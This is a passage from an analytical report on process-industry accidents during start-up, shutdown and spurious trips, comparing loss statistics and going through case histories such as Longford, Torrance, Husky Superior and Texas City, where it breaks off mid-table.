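Duguid kept adding to his database for another decade. His *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) covers 1,000 major-hazard incidents from 1940 to 2005, of which 45% happened when the plant was not in normal operation.

| Period | Incidents not in normal operation |
| --- | --- |
| 1940–1969 | 37% |
| 1970–1979 | 50% |
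| 1980–1989 | 47% |
| 1990–1999 | 42% |
| 2000–2005 | 47% |

These shares show no clear trend. The three full decades average between 250 and 330 incidents each, so chance alone can move a share by five or six points in either direction. The first and last periods contain fewer than half as many incidents as any of the decades between them, so their shares are even less certain.

The 45% is close to the famous 50%, but it covers maintenance and abnormal operation as well as start-ups and shutdowns, and Duguid doesn't publish the split. He recommends telling operators in training that "over half" of all incidents happen in these conditions, which is more than he found. The 1998 version of the database was smaller and may have had a higher share of such incidents.

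The database also covers much more than process units. A third of the petroleum incidents happened in storage, including at distribution terminals. Filling and emptying are routine for a storage tank, so "not in normal operation" means something different for a tank than for a distillation column. Duguid could include only incidents with enough information on record, and he says this was a particular problem for the years before 1970.

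### A hundred large losses

The most informative breakdown is in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, by the insurance engineers Jarvis and Goddard (2017). They studied 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million in property damage and business interruption. About half were at refineries. The list came from a loss database kept by the broker Willis. Its entries are anonymous, so Jarvis and Goddard had to identify each accident before they could look up its causes.

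They assigned each loss to one of four operating modes. "Normal" means steady running within limits. "Maintenance" means a specific maintenance job contributed directly to the loss. "Non-routine or infrequent" covers start-ups, planned shutdowns, batch operations and switching equipment, such as from one pump or reactor to another. "Abnormal or unplanned" covers upsets, running outside safe limits, and responses to events such as an unplanned shutdown.

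They also separated 43 mechanical-integrity losses from the 57 others. In these 43, a pipe, vessel, joint or seal gave way while operating within its limits, usually because of corrosion. The table gives their percentages. The numbers of losses, in brackets, and the last column are calculated from those percentages.

| Operating mode | 43 mechanical-integrity losses | 57 other losses | All 100 losses |
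| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 72% (31) | 9% (5) | 36 |
| Maintenance | 2% (1) | 28% (16) | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 19% (8) | 39% (22) | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 7% (3) | 24% (14) | 17 |

Jarvis and Goddard separately list what led to the losses in the last two rows, and the totals match those in the table. Of the 30 non-routine losses, 19 involved start-ups, nine involved equipment switching and two involved something else. None happened during a planned shutdown. The 17 abnormal losses include four after power failures, four after blockages, two after equipment trips and two after excursions outside safe operating limits.

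The 9% figure is easy to misuse because it covers only the 57 losses that remain after excluding mechanical-integrity failures, which mostly happen in normal operation. Separating those failures makes sense for an insurer deciding what to inspect, because corrosion calls for different precautions from a badly run start-up. But an estimate of the danger from stopping and restarting should count all 100 losses. Of those, 36% happened in normal operation, 47% in the two transient categories and 19% in start-up.

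Eight of the 19 start-up losses were mechanical-integrity failures. According to Jarvis and Goddard, the changing conditions of start-up exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed while the plant ran steadily. Some of these plants might have had the same accident later in normal operation, as 31 others did, so avoiding the restart might only have postponed their losses.

The absence of planned shutdowns is only weak evidence that they are safe. If plants spend 1% of their time in planned shutdowns, and those hours are as dangerous as any others, a list of 100 losses should contain about one from a planned shutdown, and the chance of finding none would be about 37%. However, the data also do not support treating "start-ups and shutdowns" as a single dangerous category.

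Clarke (2022), *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, adds two detailed case histories but no independent count of losses. Clarke, an engineer at the reinsurer Swiss Re, announces a review of 140 losses over 25 years, but he attributes his percentages to "the 2016 analysis", which is the full report behind Jarvis and Goddard's paper. His 57% of losses from "operations-related" failures are their 57 losses, and his 63% in transient operations is their 39% plus 24%. He gives no breakdown of the 40 additional losses.

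### From a share to a rate

To turn a share of accidents into a rate, one also needs the share of time that plants spend in each condition. If a fraction s of accidents happens in a mode that takes up a fraction p of the time, the hourly accident rate in that mode, relative to the rate in the remaining time, is:

relative rate = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

If half of the accidents happen in a tenth of the time, the hourly accident rate during transient operation is 1 ÷ (0.1 / 0.9), or nine, times the rate during the rest of the time. Dividing 50% by 10% gives five, which is the ratio to the average rate over all hours, including transient ones.

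The next table shows how the result depends on both inputs, with rows for the insurance review's 24%, Duguid's 45% and the much-quoted 50%.

| Share of accidents | 2% of the time | 5% of the time | 10% of the time | 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 40 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 50% | 49 | 19 | 9 | 4 |

The share of time that plants spend in start-ups and shutdowns matters at least as much as the share of accidents, but the sources give far less evidence for it. The Chemical Processing article says "less than 10%" without any measurement of plant hours. Krembs and Connolly offer only an example, a unit that runs for three years and then stops for a turnaround of a few weeks, which comes to 2% or 3%. The two figures also measure different things, since the first is time in any transient operation and the second is mostly time when the plant is standing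 still.

Such a mismatch can inflate the result a good deal. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, claim that a major accident is 30 to 50 times more likely during start-up, shutdown or maintenance on a running plant. Both work for the Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy. They list 47 accidents, 31 of them (66%) in non-routine operation, and assume that most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. With 66% and 5%, the formula gives 37. But eight of the 31 accidents happened during maintenance on a running plant, and the hours spent on that maintenance are not part of the 5%. Counting those eight against running time lowers the factor to about 18. Even this lower figure rests on the assumption that plants spend all their downtime starting up, shutting down or doing risky work.

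Jarvis and Goddard's 19 start-up losses would be no more than a fair share only if plants spent 19% of their time, or ten weeks a year, starting up. With only 19 cases, the true share could be as low as 12%, but that would still mean more than six weeks a year. Continuous plants spend far less time than that starting up, so the comparison doesn't require an exact figure. If start-up takes 1% of the time, or three to four days a year, the hourly rate of losses during start-up is about 23 times the rate during all other operation. If it takes 3%, the rate is about eight times as high.

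So we can be fairly confident that start-up raises the hourly rate of large losses in continuous plants, though any particular multiplier is close to a guess. The same reasoning doesn't work for batch plants, because start-ups may well take up a fifth of their time or more.

### Where normal operation ends

The shares of accidents attributed to start-ups and shutdowns depend on how the analyst classifies each one. CSB's digest presents three accidents as examples from start-ups and shutdowns. Bridges and Clark list the same three but classify only one, at Bayer CropScience in 2008, as a start-up accident. They put the 2001 accident at BP Amoco under maintenance on a running plant and the 2002 explosion at First Chemical under normal operation, although the column that exploded there had stood idle for five weeks.

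Sources also disagree in the other direction. Bridges and Clark count the cleaning of a reactor at Formosa Plastics in 2004 as non-routine, but Clarke's account of the accident indicates that operators cleaned the reactor after each batch, which makes the task very routine. Bridges and Clark also count a pump changeover at a refinery in 2004 as normal operation, whereas Jarvis and Goddard classify equipment switching as non-routine.

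| Source | Accidents counted | Outside normal operation | In start-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krembs and Connolly | 150 largest property losses, 1959–1988 | 24% | Not given |
| Duguid | 1,000 incidents, 1940–2005 | 45% | Not given |
| Jarvis and Goddard | 100 losses above $50 million, 1996–2015 | 64% | 19% |
| Bridges and Clark | 47 accidents, 1987–2010 | 66% | 28% |
| CCPS | 38 CSB investigations, 1998–2005 | Not given | 8% (continuous equipment only) |

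Much of the spread in the third column comes from definitions. Krembs and Connolly's category consists of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. Under roughly the same definition, which leaves out equipment switching and upsets, Jarvis and Goddard's share falls from 64% to 36%. That is still higher than 24%, but the gap is less than a third of the original.

Some of the figures in circulation are well above any in the table. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' course description, *PHA/HAZOP of Procedures*, puts 45% of major accidents in start-up and another 30% in shutdown and maintenance on running plants, citing unnamed "industry data". The 45% is more than twice Jarvis and Goddard's share for start-up. It also matches Duguid's share for everything outside normal operation, possibly by coincidence. Ebrahim and Luna (2013), in *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, give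 approximately 65% for start-up and shutdown together, citing only "statistics". Bridges and Clark cite a 1989 paper by B. Rasmussen for a share of 60–75% outside routine operation in continuous processes between 1970 and 1989. That is hard to reconcile with the 24% that the insurance review found over much of the same period, unless the two used very different definitions or sets of accidents.

### Which accidents get counted

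None of the lists is a random sample. Bridges and Clark call theirs a "random selection", but they don't explain what they selected from or how. *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) describes the same 47 accidents as the "47 largest" of their period, which can't be right, since one of them killed and injured nobody. It also raises the share outside routine operation to 69%, but no whole number of accidents out of 47 gives that percentage. Both papers add that a poll of more than 50 of the consultancy's clients gave 70%, but neither gives any details of the poll.

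The insurers' lists have a clear criterion, the cost of the loss. Jarvis and Goddard warn that they may have missed accidents that killed people without destroying much property, and that their figures are not "a detailed statistical analysis". They also left out losses whose causes they could not establish. A list of large losses can't show whether start-ups cause more fires or whether fires that begin during start-up grow larger. Either would make restarts more dangerous, so the distinction may not matter to managers deciding how much to worry about them. But the multipliers above apply to very large losses and may not hold for ordinary leaks and injuries. Krembs and Connolly note that conclusions drawn from common, minor events can differ significantly from those drawn from rare, severe ones.

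One less selective set of data shows a different pattern. After an explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas killed 23 people in 1989, the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, reviewed its own accident investigations in the petrochemical industry for that year. *Industry Accident History*, a chapter of OSHA's report on the explosion, reports that 77% of the accidents happened during regular parts of people's jobs and only 23% during unique or infrequent tasks.

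This is weak evidence against the usual picture. OSHA classified the worker's task, not the state of the plant, so a fitter who opens pipes every week counts as doing a regular job even if the unit around him is about to restart. OSHA also had only 30 investigations on file, 27 of which involved deaths or injuries. And 23% would still be a high share if infrequent tasks took up only a few per cent of working time.

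The lists are also not fully independent. Texas City is in both CCPS's count and Bridges and Clark's, and Duguid's period overlaps with all the others. The most recent breakdown stops at 2015. Counts from larger public registers, such as the French government's ARIA database and the European Union's eMARS, could reduce the bias towards expensive American accidents. But calculating accident rates would also require data from the plants on the hours spent in each mode and the number of start-ups.

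### Restarts after a trip

The most relevant number for spurious trips would be the chance of an accident per restart after a trip. None of these sources gives that number, and most don't distinguish these restarts from start-ups after a turnaround.

Bridges and Clark's list includes 13 start-ups, and they say what came before five of them. Three followed maintenance, one followed an emergency shutdown (at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994), and one was the first start-up of a new process. Other sources describe what preceded two more. Bridges and Marshall mention that the 1993 accident at Ashland Oil followed a two-week turnaround, and according to CSB the Bayer unit was restarting after a long outage to replace a vessel and upgrade its control system. In total, five start-ups followed planned work, one followed an emergency shutdown, one was a first start-up, and six are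 unexplained. These figures can't show whether start-ups are more dangerous after planned work, because nobody has counted how many start-ups of each kind took place without an accident.

In Jarvis and Goddard's data, two of the 100 losses began with an equipment trip. They don't report whether either trip was spurious, or whether the loss happened during the stop or the restart. Their 19 start-up losses could also include some during restarts after trips, although they describe start-up losses in general as happening during "planned start-up". They might instead have counted losses during unplanned restarts in their abnormal category, since it includes the response to an unplanned shutdown.

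The profession does have finer categories. Vaughen (2020), in *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations*, distinguishes ten kinds of start-up and shutdown across normal, abnormal and emergency operations. CCPS's 2021 book, *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode*, separates start-ups after planned, unscheduled and emergency shutdowns. Vaughen reviewed more than 50 incidents, but he chose them because they happened during start-ups and shutdowns, so we can't use them to estimate how common such incidents are compared with others.

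There is no count by type of restart, so the best available estimate uses the multiplier for transient operation in general. If a restart after a trip takes one day and each hour of it carries nine times the normal risk, each spurious trip adds about as much risk as eight extra days of normal running, not counting any risk from the stop itself. With the factor of 23 from the start-up losses, the added risk equals that of 22 extra days. Both results assume that a plant restarting after a false alarm is as dangerous as one restarting after a turnaround with new equipment and newly opened pipework.

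## What makes stopping and restarting a plant dangerous?

A trip usually stops the flow through a plant but leaves heat, pressure and chemicals inside. In steady running, the flow often keeps these under control, for example by carrying heat away, warming a vessel that would otherwise freeze, or keeping air and fuel apart. That control ends when the flow stops, and the restart then returns heat and pressure to equipment whose condition has changed during the shutdown.

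None of the eight accidents in the table is known to have begun with a spurious trip, but in most of them a spurious trip could have left the plant in much the same state. The main limit of this comparison is time, because a crew can often restart a plant within hours of a spurious trip, whereas some of these accidents took days or weeks to develop.

| Accident | What began the sequence | Time from the stop to the accident | Could a spurious trip have begun it? |
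| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Chemical, Pascagoula, 2002 | Operators stopped the feed after trouble upstream | Five weeks | Yes, if the restart was long delayed |
| BP Amoco, Augusta, 2001 | Operators aborted a start-up | 12 hours | Yes |
| Esso, Longford, 1998 | Pumps tripped on a real low flow | Four hours | Yes, in that morning's conditions |
| ExxonMobil, Torrance, 2015 | A machine fault put the unit on standby | Six days | In part |
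| Husky, Superior, 2018 | Planned shutdown | Same morning | Possibly |
| Williams, Geismar, 2013 | Switch to standby equipment | Minutes after heating began | Only indirectly |
| Texaco, Milford Haven, 1994 | Lightning and a fire upset several units | About five hours | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Planned shutdown with a test | Seconds after the shutdown command | Yes, in that reactor's condition |

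### Heat and reactions that outlast the feed

Closing a feed valve does not stop reactions in the material already in the vessel. Some chemicals decompose when hot and give off heat as they do, which speeds up the decomposition. If the reaction produces heat faster than the heat can escape, it runs away. A chemical that is stable for the time it normally spends in a hot vessel may decompose if a shutdown leaves it there for a week.

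First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, purified mononitrotoluene (MNT), an ingredient of dyes and rubber chemicals, in a 44-metre distillation column. CSB's *Explosion and Fire* (2003) traces the accident to 7 September 2002, when operators stopped the feed because of trouble with an acid concentrator upstream. They left about 4,500 litres of MNT in the column with the heating on. On 22 September a fire in another unit threatened the steam supply, and operators quickly closed the steam valves to the column's heaters. The bottom of the column should then have cooled towards the outdoor temperature, but five days later it was still at about 150°C and nobody was monitoring it.

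The closed valves were leaking. In tests after the accident, one of them let through more than 80 kg of steam an hour. On 29 September the plant shut down its boilers for maintenance, which cut off the leaking steam, and the column cooled. The plant restarted the boilers on 5 October, and the leaking steam heated the MNT to about 213°C, compared with 177°C in normal running. Over the next eight days the temperature rose past 232°C. Early on 13 October the column exploded, injuring three people in the control room. A six-tonne piece of it flew about 335 metres and landed some 15 metres from a crude oil tank.

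Laboratory tests for CSB measured how long MNT can stay hot before it starts to heat itself. Extrapolating the results to the column's temperatures gave about 35 days at 213°C but little more than one day at 234°C. Moist steam at the plant's supply pressure condenses at about 217°C and cannot heat anything much beyond that, so the last 15 degrees or more of the rise probably came largely from the MNT itself.

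The column had eight temperature sensors, but none had an alarm, and no protective function cut off the steam at high temperature. Another column on the site, which processed the same chemical in batches, had both safeguards. First Chemical had added them after a hazard review in 1996, but did not add them to the older continuous column. In its digest on start-ups and shutdowns, CSB advises plants to keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of equipment on standby, and to set conditions under which operators must empty it.

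A spurious trip that stopped the feed could also have left the column full and hot, but a restart within a day or two would have moved the MNT out long before it decomposed. This stop was dangerous because it was long. Demand for the product was low, so managers decided to leave the column idle until after the October maintenance.

The accident at BP Amoco's plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, developed over half a day. The plant made a type of nylon in a heated reactor and finished it in an extruder, which kneads and pushes hot plastic with turning screws. During start-up, the reactor's output went to a waste vessel, the catch tank, until the extruder was ready. According to CSB's *Thermal Decomposition Incident* (2002), operators restarted the reactor at 1:29 pm on 12 March 2001, after a shutdown to repair the extruder. They skipped the short test run of the extruder that the checklist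 called for, and at 2:17 pm they found that its screws would not turn. Ash from a small fire inside the extruder had probably jammed them.

Molten plastic kept flowing into the catch tank while staff tried to fix the extruder. They gave up and stopped feeding in raw materials at about 2:35 pm, after 66 minutes. The flow usually lasted 50 minutes, and the original procedure had allowed 30. In a normal shutdown, solvent and then water would have flushed the equipment and cooled the plastic in the tank until it set. But the tank's cover began to leak vapour, so operators sent the rest of the flush to a different vessel.

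Without that cooling, only the outside of the plastic hardened, to a depth of 8–13 cm. The core stayed molten, continued to react and decompose, and gave off gas. The plastic foamed, filled the tank and pushed into the vent pipe, where it set solid and trapped the gas. At 2:36 the next morning, after workers had removed 22 of the cover's 44 bolts, the pressure blew the cover off and killed three of them. Plastic had also entered the line with the pressure gauge, and the drains that should have let workers check for pressure were often plugged.

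The sequence began with an aborted start-up, but a spurious trip of the extruder in normal production could have had the same result, because the reactor would still have been running and operators would have diverted its output to the same tank. On at least two earlier occasions, extruder trouble had led them to overfill one of the two waste vessels and plug the vent line the vessels shared. Restarting quickly would not have removed the danger, because the plastic was already in the tank.

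### Cold metal and warm oil

Steel that is tough at its working temperature can become brittle when it is very cold. A small, normally harmless flaw can then grow into a crack that runs through the metal almost instantly. Warming the steel unevenly adds to the risk because the warmer part expands and pulls on the colder part.

Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, circulated oil through cold vessels, where it absorbed the heavier components of natural gas, and then through hot vessels, where these components were driven off. A heat exchanger at the foot of one distillation column, heated by the returning warm oil, normally ran at about 100°C.

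During the night before 25 September 1998, cold liquid condensed from the gas faster than usual. It built up in one of the absorbers, rose above the range of the level instrument and probably overflowed into the oil. This upset the levels elsewhere, and a controller closed a valve on the oil line. At 8:19 am the oil circulation pumps tripped on low flow. The trip was not spurious, because the flow really was low and the trip protected the pumps as intended.

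The pump shutdown made matters worse for the rest of the plant. The warm oil stopped but the cold liquid kept coming, and according to later simulations the heat exchanger had reached −48°C by 9:30 am. Ice formed on the equipment, and a neighbouring exchanger began to leak as its joints distorted. Operators tried several times to restart the pumps. Investigators never established why the attempts failed, but one possibility is that operators had to hold the start button down until oil was flowing, to override the low-flow trip. Usually one pump was already running, and a quick press was enough.

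Supervisors shut off the gas soon after 11 am but left the oil circuit under pressure. Around noon they decided to restart the oil flow slowly, hoping that its warmth would stop the leak. At 12:25 pm, a few minutes after the pumps apparently restarted, the cold heat exchanger broke open and released more than 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The accident killed two people and injured eight, and most gas customers in the state of Victoria lost their supply for about two weeks.

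The metallurgical evidence points to the restart as the final cause. Even at −48°C, the exchanger would not have failed under its internal pressure alone, but a temperature difference of about 20°C within the metal would have added enough stress to break it. Yet the coroner's finding, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, quotes the Royal Commission's view that restarting the pumps "within reasonable time" would likely have averted the failure. Pumping warm oil was therefore the right action at 8:30, but it had become fatal four hours later. A rule such as "restart promptly" or "wait until everything is understood" would not have been reliable unless someone also checked the temperature of the metal.

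A spurious trip of the pumps would have stopped the warm oil just as the real one did. But the chilling also depended on the overflowing liquid, so without it the same trip might have caused nothing worse than lost production. Operators could have prevented the chilling by closing off the flow from the absorbers. An earlier version of their instructions included this step without the reason for it, and the step disappeared when the company standardised its procedures.

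Esso also missed other chances to find the hazard. Clarke (2000) mentions a cold-temperature incident a month before the disaster, at a site where staff generally did not report process upsets as incidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* reports that the company never did a HAZOP of this part of the plant, although its own management system required one.

Temperature changes can also damage metal slowly. Repeated heating and cooling makes it expand and contract until it cracks, which engineers call thermal fatigue. Federal investigators found that thermal fatigue was the probable cause of a 2016 explosion at a gas plant in Pascagoula (a different site from First Chemical's), where an aluminium heat exchanger failed, according to ISHN's *CSB IDs cause of 2016 Pascagoula gas plant explosion*. Every trip and restart adds a temperature cycle, so a spurious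 trip can shorten a plant's life even when the restart goes well.

### Barriers that depend on flow

Some plants keep incompatible substances apart with pressure and moving material instead of a solid wall. The fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit found in many refineries, for example, breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a hot powdered catalyst that circulates between two vessels. One vessel, the reactor, contains hydrocarbons, and the other, the regenerator, contains air, which burns carbon deposits off the catalyst. Slide valves control the flow of catalyst between them, and the catalyst piled up above each valve acts as a seal. If the catalyst drains away or the pressures change, air and hydrocarbons can mix.

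At ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, hydrocarbons and air mixed while the fluid catalytic cracking (FCC) unit was on standby. According to ISHN's *Multiple safety deficiencies led to 2015 explosion at ExxonMobil refinery*, trouble with an expander, a turbine driven by the regenerator's exhaust gas, idled the unit on 12 February 2015. Operators put it into a standby condition called "safe park" and fed steam into the reactor as a barrier against hydrocarbons.

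The barrier was weak partly because the slide valve below the reactor was worn and could no longer hold a seal of catalyst. BIC Magazine's *ExxonMobil Torrance blast stemmed from PSM issues, CSB says* describes how steam from the reactor escaped when a crew opened a flange (a bolted pipe joint) on the expander for repairs. Operators then reduced the steam so the work could continue. Meanwhile, a leaking heat exchanger was letting light hydrocarbons into the distillation column connected to the reactor. With less steam to hold them back, these hydrocarbons flowed through the reactor and the worn valve to the air side of the unit.

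On 18 February, hydrocarbons reached the electrostatic precipitator, which uses high voltage to remove dust from the exhaust gas. It was still switched on, and the hydrocarbons ignited and blew it apart. CSB concluded that the failed slide valve had let them reach it. Section headings in CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Investigation Report* also point to the decisions to go ahead with work that day although staff knew the valve was leaking, and to keep the unit in safe park when it could have been shut down fully.

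Safe park was therefore safe only while the steam flow was high enough. Unlike a valve held closed by a spring, it depended on a steady supply of steam and on people who understood its purpose. When CSB (2021) closed its recommendation on the subject, it recorded that ExxonMobil had no operating procedure for safe park. The refinery's next owner wrote one. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* for Torrance, that owner also made sure the safe park and emergency shutdown procedures include a steam barrier, and changed the control logic so that the precipitator switches off if the main air blower stops.

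A false fault signal from the expander could also have idled the unit. But with nothing to repair, there would have been no reason to open the flange and probably no reason to cut the steam. A spurious trip could have started the sequence but would have been less likely to complete it, especially if the unit had restarted within hours.

Three years later, the leak ran in the opposite direction at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. On 26 April 2018, operators were shutting down the FCC unit for planned maintenance. They closed both slide valves, as the shutdown procedure required, according to CSB's first *Factual Investigative Update*. Here too, the valve below the reactor was worn. Catalyst drained through it, and air from the regenerator passed into the reactor and on to the equipment that separates light gases. Two vessels there, called absorbers, filled with a flammable mixture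 and exploded.

Debris punctured an asphalt tank about 60 metres away. About 17,000 barrels of asphalt escaped and later caught fire, and 36 workers needed medical treatment, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* for Superior. Jasi's *CSB identifies six key safety issues* puts the damage at about $550 million and reports that fragments flew as far as 365 metres. CSB had published its investigation of Torrance less than a year before the accident, and failure to learn from it was one of the six safety issues CSB identified.

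CSB's second *Factual Investigative Update* compares the Torrance and Superior accidents. Before each accident, the refinery's hazard analysis had considered a slide valve that let hydrocarbons or air through to the wrong side, but the safeguards listed for this were ineffective. At Torrance, the precipitator relied on carbon monoxide monitors, which do not detect hydrocarbon vapour. At Superior, critical safeguards were missing and staff followed incorrect procedures, according to CSB's Owens, quoted in Chemical Processing's *CSB Releases Safety Video on Husky Superior Explosion*. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) also lists transient operation safeguards first among its safety issues.

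The Superior accident happened too late to be included in Jarvis and Goddard's list, which had no losses from planned shutdowns. It cost about eleven times the list's threshold for inclusion. One case is little evidence of how often planned shutdowns cause large losses, but it shows that they can cause very large ones.

A spurious trip might have done the same. An emergency trip of an FCC unit normally closes the slide valves too, so it would have relied on the same worn valve. Whether enough air would have got through depends on details such as whether the air blower kept running and how soon operators established a steam barrier. Operators would also have had less time to prepare than in a planned shutdown.

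### Liquid trapped in idle equipment

Liquid can collect in idle equipment through a valve that leaks or was left open, and people often assume the equipment is empty. This is dangerous if the equipment is closed at both ends, because liquids expand when warmed. Any gas above the liquid can compress to make room, but once the liquid fills the space, the pressure rises steeply. The rise per degree is roughly the liquid's thermal expansion divided by its compressibility. For liquid propane near room temperature, that is about 5 bar per degree, so ten degrees of warming can add around 50 bar.

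The Chemical Safety Board's 2016 report on the accident at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, on 13 June 2013 describes a distillation column with two heat exchangers that used hot water to boil propane. Originally both ran all the time. In 2001 the plant added valves so that one could run while the other was kept clean in reserve. The new valves could also cut the reserve exchanger off from the relief valve on the column.

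By June 2013 the reserve exchanger had been idle for 16 months. Staff believed it contained no propane, but liquid propane had entered through a valve that leaked or had been open by mistake. When the flow of hot water through the working exchanger dropped, a supervisor apparently suspected fouling and sent hot water into the reserve one. The propane had no room to expand and no path to the relief valve. The exchanger burst within minutes, and the explosion and fire killed two workers and injured 167 people.

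The plant was running when the accident happened, and no trip, planned shutdown or restart was involved. The accident belongs with the equipment switching that Jarvis and Goddard counted as non-routine. A spurious trip could lead to it only indirectly, for example by stopping the working equipment and prompting a hurried switch to the spare. But a trip can set up the same physical mechanism directly by closing several valves and trapping liquid in the pipe between them, where sunshine or a nearby hot pipe can heat it. Designers therefore fit small relief valves to such sections.

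### Neighbouring units and the flare

A trip rarely affects only the unit it stops. Upstream units have nowhere to send their product, and downstream units lose their feed. Units often share steam, power and cooling water as well. Gas that the stopped unit can no longer process may go to the flare, and liquid can enter the flare system with it. The flare is designed for a certain combination of simultaneous releases.

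Two of the accidents above show smaller versions of this. At Pascagoula, trouble in an upstream unit stopped the column, and a fire in another unit then led operators to shut off the column's steam in a hurry. At Longford, a liquids-recovery plant shut down at 9:37 am, while the heat exchanger was at its coldest. It produced alarms every few minutes for the next hour or so. Three operators spent an hour and a half trying to restart it, though they could have left it alone because it only improved efficiency.

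A larger example is the accident at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, the only one in Bridges and Clark's list that is known to have followed an emergency shutdown. Britain's Health and Safety Executive described it in a 1997 report, *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire in the crude distillation unit and disturbed the power supply. Operators shut down most of the refinery but kept the FCC unit running. During the disturbance, a valve on the outlet of one of the FCC unit's distillation columns stuck closed, while the control room display showed it as open.

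Liquid kept flowing into the column but could not get out. The pressure rose, the relief valves opened, and hydrocarbons poured into the flare system. A drum should have caught the liquid and let only gas through to the flare, but it overfilled. Its outlet pipe was corroded and was not designed to carry liquid. About five hours after the lightning, the pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the operators received 275 alarms.

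Lightning began this sequence, but a spurious trip of a large unit or of the power supply could have caused a similar upset. Neighbouring units lose their feed, steam or outlet whether or not the trip was justified, and the disturbance may drive them to conditions that require trips of their own. A spurious trip in one unit can therefore create real demands in others, and an estimate that counts only the restart of the tripped unit will miss that part of the risk.

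### When the stop itself adds to the hazard

In all the cases so far, the danger came after the stop or from the work that followed it. At the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986, the shutdown itself probably made the accident worse. The comparison with process plants is limited, because a nuclear reactor can multiply its power within seconds and no chemical plant shuts down with control rods. But the accident is the clearest case of a protective action that at first had the opposite of its intended effect.

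Control rods slow a nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than the cooling water it displaced, which made the rods more effective when they were fully in. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so a fully raised rod left more than a metre of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out, and the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Full insertion took nearly 20 seconds.

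On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were shutting down the fourth reactor for planned maintenance and testing whether its slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had fallen far below the planned level, and they had raised almost all the control rods to keep it running. At 1:23:40 am they pressed the emergency shutdown button. Within seconds the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

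The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, in its 1992 report *INSAG-7*, judged that inserting the rods probably contributed decisively to the surge. Steam bubbles in the core were also adding to the reaction as the cooling flow fell. Soviet specialists had observed the rod effect at another reactor in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it could be with so many rods raised. A false shutdown signal in that condition would also have inserted the rods, with the same initial effect.

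## What happened at Texas City in 2005, and what does it show?

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it after a month of maintenance. Flammable liquid overflowed and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The accident is rightly a standard example of the dangers of start-up, but this start-up did not follow a spurious trip. The tower had no automatic trip on high level, and a working one would have cut off the feed about ten hours before the explosion.

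### The tower and its instruments

The tower was part of a unit that made high-octane components for petrol. CSB's final investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), calls it the raffinate splitter. It separated raffinate, a mixture of mostly straight-chain hydrocarbons, into a light and a heavy product. The tower was 52 m tall and 3.8 m wide. Feed entered near the middle, and heavy liquid collected at the bottom, where a pump circulated it through a furnace to boil off the lighter components. Their vapour flowed from the top down a 45-metre pipe to the condensers. Some of the heavy liquid went to storage through a level control valve, which in automatic mode kept the level at the bottom steady.

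In normal operation, liquid filled only about the bottom two metres of the tower, so the level transmitter covered just a 1.5-metre span near the base. It sensed how strongly the liquid lifted a submerged body called a displacer. One alarm used the transmitter's signal and sounded at 72% of the span, or 2.3 m above the base. A separate switch triggered a backup alarm at 78%, or 2.4 m. Staff outside could also check the level by eye through a window called a sight glass.

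The start-up procedure required operators to fill the tower until the level transmitter read 50%, then put the level valve in automatic so that heavy raffinate would flow out as feed came in. They then had to raise the temperature of the liquid returning from the furnace to 135°C, by no more than 28°C an hour.

Three relief valves on the overhead pipe protected the tower against high pressure. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch liquid and let vapour escape through a tall stack, which had no flare.

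### Three hours with the outlet shut

The night shift's lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 am. The alarm set for 72% sounded at 3:09, but the backup alarm didn't, because worn parts had jammed its switch. He kept filling the tower until the transmitter read 99%, then stopped and left the level valve closed. The CSB later calculated that the liquid was by then above the transmitter's range.

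The day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 with the valve still closed. The control board operator believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage, but the lead operator believed he had said this about the light product. A faulty flow reading added to the confusion by showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower when little or nothing was. About 20,000 barrels a day were going in, enough to raise the level by nearly 12 m an hour.

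The transmitter showed the level going down.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of night filling | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

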